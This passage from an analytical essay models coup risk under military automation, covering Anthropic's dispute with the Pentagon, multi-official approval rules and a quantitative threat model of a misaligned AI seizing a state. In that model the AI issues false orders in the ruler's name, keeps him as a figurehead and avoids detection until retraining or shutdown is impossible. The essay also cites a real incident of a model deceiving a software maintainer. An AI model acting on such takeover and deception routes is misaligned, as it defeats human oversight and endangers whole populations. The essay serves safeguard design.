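That is about seven months after Trump's order. The lawsuits may have slowed the change, so a government in a hurry might need less time. Either way, it is far longer than a coup takes. In the compliance arithmetic, the chance of replacing the supplier in time was close to 0 if the government had one night and close to 1 if it had a year.

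But Anthropic could not have used those seven months to stop an illegal operation. Its rules for military use existed only in a contract, which it had no technical means to enforce, and it could not see what the department asked Claude to do. A usurper willing to break the constitution would also break a contract, so during a seizure the restrictions trained into Claude would have been the only obstacle to his using it.

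The consequences of refusing will influence what other suppliers do. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its request for a rehearing, it argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, raises a similar concern that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic and CCIA both have a commercial interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable. Suppliers that watch another lose its contracts may all become more willing to comply at the same time.

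There is also a serious argument against giving suppliers such power. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the appeals judges, who wrote that the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, who might also try to seize power. A company's veto adds one more person whose agreement the leader needs, without making that person accountable to the public.

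### Keeping the number high by design

Forethought proposes keeping more people in the chain of command. Orders to autonomous forces would pass through several officers or need approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judicial veto. No single person would control enough machines to stage a coup. The military would use AI from several independent developers, and government AI would not serve partisan interests.

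Dividing the machines among commanders protects the state only if the other commanders would use theirs against one who tried to seize power, or if no large operation can begin without their consent. If ten officers each control a tenth of the machines in the invented state, each has a force equal to 1,800 soldiers. One of them could seize the capital with that force if the other nine waited to see who won.

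Suppose any large operation needs approval from k of n officials. A usurper has to win over k of them, and n − k + 1 refusals stop him. With a rule of five out of nine, any five officials can approve an operation or block it. If each official independently has a 30 percent chance of approving an illegal order, it goes through about 10 percent of the time. With a rule of seven out of nine, the chance is 0.4 percent.

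A leader who appoints the officials can remove much of this protection. The table assumes that his loyal appointees always approve and that each of the other officials still has a 30 percent chance of approving.

| Loyal appointees | Chance of approval, 5 of 9 | Chance of approval, 7 of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 35% | 3% |
| 4 | 83% | 16% |
| 5 | 100% | 35% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

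Under the rule of five, a leader with four loyalists among the nine officials needs only one more approval. If the law limits vacancies to one a year, he needs four years to appoint those loyalists, but if he can dismiss officials at will, he may be able to do it in a day. Parliament or the courts could choose some of the nine instead, but the officials still may not decide independently. If they all consult the same AI adviser or hear the same false report of an attack, they may all approve.

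Using several suppliers limits the damage from a hack or a hidden loyalty, but it also weakens each supplier's power to refuse, as Anthropic discovered. Suppose each of four suppliers independently has a 50 percent chance of agreeing to an illegal use. If any one of them can do the whole job, the usurper has a 94 percent chance of getting it done. If each provides a different essential part, he needs all four to agree, and his chance falls to 6 percent. A government that wants protection from its own leader would therefore need some suppliers whose parts cannot replace one another, although this would make ordinary failures more disruptive.

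Limits on domestic use target a usurper more directly. An army could let its drones fight abroad under normal command but require outside approval before they operate at home. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans was a limit of this kind. But governments have lawful reasons to use force and surveillance at home, and a leader can call his opponents terrorists or declare an emergency.

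### Speed in war and removal by the leader

Commanders object that an army can't wait for nine signatures while missiles are in the air. Their objection is strong if all nine officials must approve, but much weaker if seven or five approvals are enough. If each official has a 90 percent chance of being reachable and approving an urgent lawful order in time, the order goes through only 39 percent of the time when all nine must approve, compared with 95 percent when seven must and 99.9 percent when five must.

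The rule also need not apply to everything. A system that shoots down missiles can act without approval because it has only seconds to respond, which is rarely true of sending hundreds of armed robots into the capital. This argument is weakest for a country under invasion, where the fighting is at home and officials may be dead or out of contact. A wartime exception would help, but it would give a leader a reason to provoke a war. The appeals court found that Yoon had tried to do this by sending drones over North Korea.

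The other objection is that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup is strong enough to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. Some can't be removed without the consent of people who would lose power by giving it. Safeguards that cause little inconvenience in normal times are harder to call a burden. Many leaders may consider seizing power only when they see an easy opportunity, so safeguards could deter them even if a determined plotter would still try. Nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to want protection.

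Forethought gives the terms of service in a supplier's contract as an example of a safeguard that a government cannot change alone. The Anthropic case weakens this example considerably, because Hegseth could not rewrite Anthropic's terms but could exclude the company and use other suppliers. Legislation would be harder to escape this way because it would apply to every supplier.

The argument about opportunity seems stronger. Removing a safeguard takes time and usually happens in public. Hegseth's exclusion of Anthropic led to two lawsuits, a dissent and months of news coverage, although the department continued to replace Claude. Removing a panel of nine officials before a self-coup would give legislators and officers a similar warning. The warning would protect them only if they acted on it while the regime still needed enough of them.

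## How many people a misaligned AI would need inside a regime

In the cases so far, the machines have obeyed a ruler or a plotter. A misaligned AI has aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it could use a regime's machines to pursue them. Suppose one AI system in the invented state reads the informers' reports, drafts the orders and steers the drones, and nobody knows it is misaligned. No AI system has tried to take over a state, so any estimate of how many people one would need has to start from human usurpers and adjust for the differences.

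### Orders in the ruler's name

A human usurper usually has to tell at least a few people his plan, and any of them could inform on him. An AI that already drafts a ruler's orders could add some of its own, and everyone who carried them out would be cooperating unwittingly, so its plotting core would contain no people. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 20 human plotters have a 30 percent chance of keeping their secret for six months. An AI working alone has no accomplice who could expose it, although engineers might discover its aims by testing it or reading its records.

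Soldiers who believe an order is genuine are doing their job, and most people do what their superiors tell them. They don't try to guess which side will win or weigh the benefit of joining against the consequences of failure, as soldiers do in the coordination model. But the deception is fragile, because the AI is using the name of a ruler who is still in office and can deny having given the order.

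AI systems have already looked for unwitting cooperators on a tiny scale. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident that summer in which a model went beyond its instructions to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, which the maintainer would have thought was an ordinary contribution. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, although it was trying to pass a test, and deceiving one programmer is much easier than deceiving an army.

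An AI may also depend on fewer separate decisions. Ten copies of one model might all act the same way and so count as one decision instead of ten. In the earlier arithmetic, that raised the chance of success from 60 to 95 percent. Forethought makes a similar point about hidden loyalties, warning that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Uniformity is also a weakness for the AI, because engineers who find the fault in one copy have found it in all of them. Copies may also behave differently when given different instructions and information, so counting them as one decision is an assumption that favors the AI.

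An AI's main disadvantage is that it has no office or following of its own, whereas a colonel has troops who know him and a president has a party. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says leaders who centralize power today need ideologies and justifications that supporters can rally behind. A misaligned AI could use the ruler's ideology and justifications, but only while people think they are serving the ruler.

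The AI would also have trouble getting people to believe its promises. Supporters already doubt a new ruler's promises about later years, and an AI that expects to need no human supporters by then has even less reason to keep its word. It could pay people in advance if it controlled the treasury, but anyone who discovered that they were working for an AI would probably be quicker to refuse than a human usurper's follower.

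### Three regimes

Three versions of the invented state differ only in whether machines do none, half or 95 percent of the enforcement work. In each, the work equals that of 60,000 soldiers and police, and machines have the same coercive weight as the people they replaced. The government is stronger than in the earlier examples, with a regime strength (θ) of 0.7, so a usurper needs 70 percent of the coercive weight, equal to 42,000 people, to join or stand aside.

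The human faction in the table does not control the machines, which defend the government against it. The misaligned AI already runs them.

| Work done by machines | Soldiers and police left | People a human faction needs | People a misaligned AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Half | 30,000 | 42,000 (impossible) | 12,000 |
| 95 percent | 3,000 | 42,000 (impossible) | 0 |

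A human faction that the machines obeyed would need the same number of people as the AI, but it would first have to gain control of the machines through open command, a hidden loyalty or hacking. Most of the AI's advantage in this example comes from the assumption that it starts with that control.

In a regime where machines do none of the enforcement, a human faction is a greater danger than a misaligned AI, which is at best an adviser or a clerk. To seize power, the AI would need as many people as a group of colonels would, without their rank or their friends in other units. It might move a few battalions with false orders, but tens of thousands of people would have to stay deceived until the ruler had lost.

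In the half-automated regime, the machines count for as much as 30,000 people, and the AI needs another 12,000 of the 30,000 remaining soldiers and police. If each commander leads 500 of them, the AI needs 24 commanders. If each commander has an independent 5 percent chance of checking the order with the ruler in person and learning that it is false, the chance that none of them does is 0.95^24, or about 29 percent. If each has only a 1 percent chance, the chance that none does rises to about 79 percent. The simple formula p^n suits this case better than most seizures, because one commander who learns the truth can warn the others.

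Once they know, the 12,000 must decide whether to join. The AI needs 40 percent of the remaining people, so in the coordination model the threshold b / (b + k) must be at least 0.4. If a human faction that controlled the machines could offer people a benefit (b) of 1, against a loss (k) of 1 if it fails, the threshold would be 0.5 and they would join. If they expected a benefit of only 0.25 from serving an AI, with the same loss, the threshold would be 0.2 and they would refuse. Soldiers who would openly follow the human faction would therefore help the AI only if they did not know about it.

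In the third regime, the machines supply the weight of 57,000 people, well over the 42,000 required. The AI does not need to recruit or deceive any of the remaining 3,000 people, who could not stop it by refusing. It would need secrecy only before the seizure began, while people could still retrain it or switch it off.

The zero in the table leaves out the people who keep the machines running. In the earlier example, the regime needed half a person for operation and upkeep for every soldier or police officer that machines replaced. At that rate, the half-automated regime needs 15,000 such people and the nearly automated one 28,500. They only have to keep doing their usual jobs, and they would do so as readily for an AI as for the ruler if they noticed no difference. Automation therefore lowers the number of people the AI must win over or deceive about a seizure much faster than the number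 who must turn up for work. The number needed to run and maintain the machines falls only when machines can also do the upkeep.

The middle row changes if the government is weaker. If θ is 0.4, the usurper needs the weight of 24,000 people, and machines that do half the work already supply more than that.

The second and third regimes are hypothetical. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that human commanders would need to enlist fewer officers if the police force were largely automated. But it describes police robots as semi-autonomous and at an early stage. Its example, a 400-pound robot with cameras and microphones used by New York and about a dozen other police departments, is far from replacing half of a police force.

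### Could an AI persuade them instead?

An AI in the half-automated regime might try to win over some of the 12,000 openly, or gradually turn them against the ruler. The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political opinion, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

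| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans competed for cash prizes, and the debaters chose the issues. In the first two studies, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the average for AI. The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

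The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

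Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This decline matters more for a regime that needs loyalty for years than for a seizure that lasts one night.

Participants in these studies had also agreed to a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a misaligned adviser. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight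 weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Among the 30,000 soldiers and police in the half-automated regime, a shift of 1 percentage point is 300 people and a shift of 21 points is 6,300. Both are below 12,000, even on the generous assumption that everyone whose opinion changes also changes sides. An adviser that officers consulted about politics every day might change more opinions than the covert chatbot, which could influence people only when the subject came up.

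Getting people to listen is harder outside an experiment. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one American campaign's chatbot got responses from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted in 2026. Of those who responded, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand voters targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of AI-generated campaign advertising, yet Democrats did better than polls predicted. This advertising evidence is weaker, because an advertisement is not a conversation and many other things affect an election.

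Donations and opinions are poor guides to what soldiers or officials would do, partly because a participant could lose at most £1, whereas the former defence minister in Seoul received a 30-year sentence. A donation also does as much good whether or not anyone else gives, but a soldier who changes sides is safe only if enough others do the same. An AI could convince each of 12,000 people that the ruler should go and still leave each of them afraid to move first. Soldiers can also talk to their officers and comrades, while a volunteer is alone at a screen. Even among volunteers, opinions may not predict actions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated.

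These experiments could also understate the danger, because the AI might not need to change anyone's mind. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An unwitting cooperator follows what looks like a lawful order and may never hear an argument. On deception, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied. But participants had little reason to check those claims, whereas a commander who receives a strange order has good reason to check it.

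Evidence is mixed on whether people resist an AI once they recognize it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, though an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

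Learning an AI's purpose seems to affect people more than learning that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a simple AI label had little effect, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. An officer who learns that an AI drafted his orders may therefore carry on, since he may already have known that, but he is more likely to refuse if he learns that the ruler never approved them.

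### What a ruler gives up by automating

Rulers have their own reasons to replace people with machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that this restrains a government in two ways. The government cannot antagonize those forces too much, because they could overthrow it or stand by while others did. Units or individuals can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues add that machines do not build up their own power bases, take bribes or defy a ruler out of conviction, but only "if successfully controlled".

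If the machines do not obey the ruler, he has removed a protection he needed. A colonel who might have refused to fire on a crowd for the ruler might also have refused to do it for an AI, but once a machine replaces the colonel, neither needs his cooperation. Automating half the regime makes a revolt by soldiers and police impossible as long as the machines obey the ruler, but it also reduces the number of people the AI needs from 42,000 to 12,000.

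Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with a slower process, in which officials rely more and more on AI to write laws, advise ministers and keep order, until people have little influence left. This process does not require any AI to seek power, but an AI that did could benefit from it without staging a seizure, and its cooperators might never face a single moment when they had to choose whether to help.

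A ruler or plotter who uses AI to seize power illegally takes the added risk of trusting it with a great deal of force when few people can check it for him. He cannot ask ordinary engineers, auditors or officers to supervise the machines without revealing his plan, which most people would oppose. The secrecy that protects him from informers also protects a misaligned AI from inspection. He could recruit a few loyal experts, but each one adds to the plotting core, and they would have to understand systems that may be much more capable than they are.

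Forethought notes that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed until the AI seized power for itself. Plotters would be less likely to use an obviously misaligned system, so the danger comes from systems that appear obedient in every test the plotters can run.

If the AI hands the ruler power after the coup, he has some evidence that it is obedient, since a disobedient one could have kept power. That evidence is weaker if a misaligned AI would still have a use for him. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the AI is misaligned, and an obedient AI would always hand over power. If a misaligned one would do so only 10 percent of the time, receiving power should lower his estimate to about 4 percent. If it would do so 80 percent of the time, his estimate should fall only to about 26 percent.

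The second assumption is more plausible in the half-automated regime than in the nearly automated one. Soldiers obey orders given in the ruler's name, his 200 supporters expect him to pay them, and foreign governments recognize him. While the AI still needs 12,000 people, keeping him in office may be the easiest way to get their cooperation. He would then be its most useful unwitting cooperator. It is hard to say whether such a state has had a human coup or an AI takeover, because the apparent ruler stays in office only as long as the AI needs him.

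### Why the AI might still need people

A ruler who fears losing control could keep people in place, but how well this would work depends on the strength of the regime. By the earlier formulas, a government that controls its machines is safe from its own forces once the machines' share of coercive weight (a) is above 1 − θ. If a misaligned AI controls the machines instead, it can seize the state without any people once a reaches θ.

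With θ = 0.7, these points are 30 percent and 70 percent. A ruler who automates half of the work is between them, so he is safe from a revolt by his own forces and can still defeat the AI if enough of the remaining 30,000 people stay loyal. Weak rulers have the most reason to replace their soldiers, but with θ = 0.4, no level of automation protects them from both a revolt and the AI. The AI needs no human help once 40 percent of the work is automated, while the ruler is not safe from a revolt until more than 60 percent is.

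Even a strong ruler would find it hard to stop automating at the right point, because nobody has measured either quantity. Experience would also push him towards more machines, since no AI has yet overthrown a ruler, while in Svolik's data insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means. Kulveit and colleagues add that states which keep people in defence may fall behind rivals that give AI more power. The people he keeps must also be able to receive and check orders without going through the AI. Otherwise, the 12,000 it needs may follow its orders.

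An off-switch would give those people more power. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote switch that humans control and that does not depend on the AI's judgment. If someone used it in the half-automated regime, only the 30,000 people would count, and the AI would need 21,000 of them (70 percent) instead of 12,000. But the switch would also let a human faction that got hold of it succeed with 21,000 people, when it previously had no chance. In the nearly automated regime, switching off the machines would leave 3,000 soldiers and police for 10 million people, so a ruler might hesitate too long.

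An AI that could build its own weapons and factories might not need the regime, in which case none of these numbers would apply to it.

Separate systems could also check one another. Suppose five independent AI systems each do a tenth of the enforcement work in the half-automated regime, and one of them is misaligned. That system counts as 6,000 people. If the other four defend the government, it cannot reach the 42,000 it needs, even if all 30,000 soldiers and police join it. If two systems act together, they need all 30,000 to join them.

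The protection is much weaker if the other four systems do nothing in a crisis. The total weight that counts falls to 36,000, and 70 percent of that is 25,200, so the misaligned system needs 19,200 people, which is still more than the 12,000 it would need if it ran all the machines. But buying from five suppliers doesn't guarantee five independent systems. Forethought warns that if every supplier uses AI from a single project, that project could subvert all the weapons they produce. A fault in a shared model could have the same effect without anyone intending it, and the number of people needed would drop back to 12,000.
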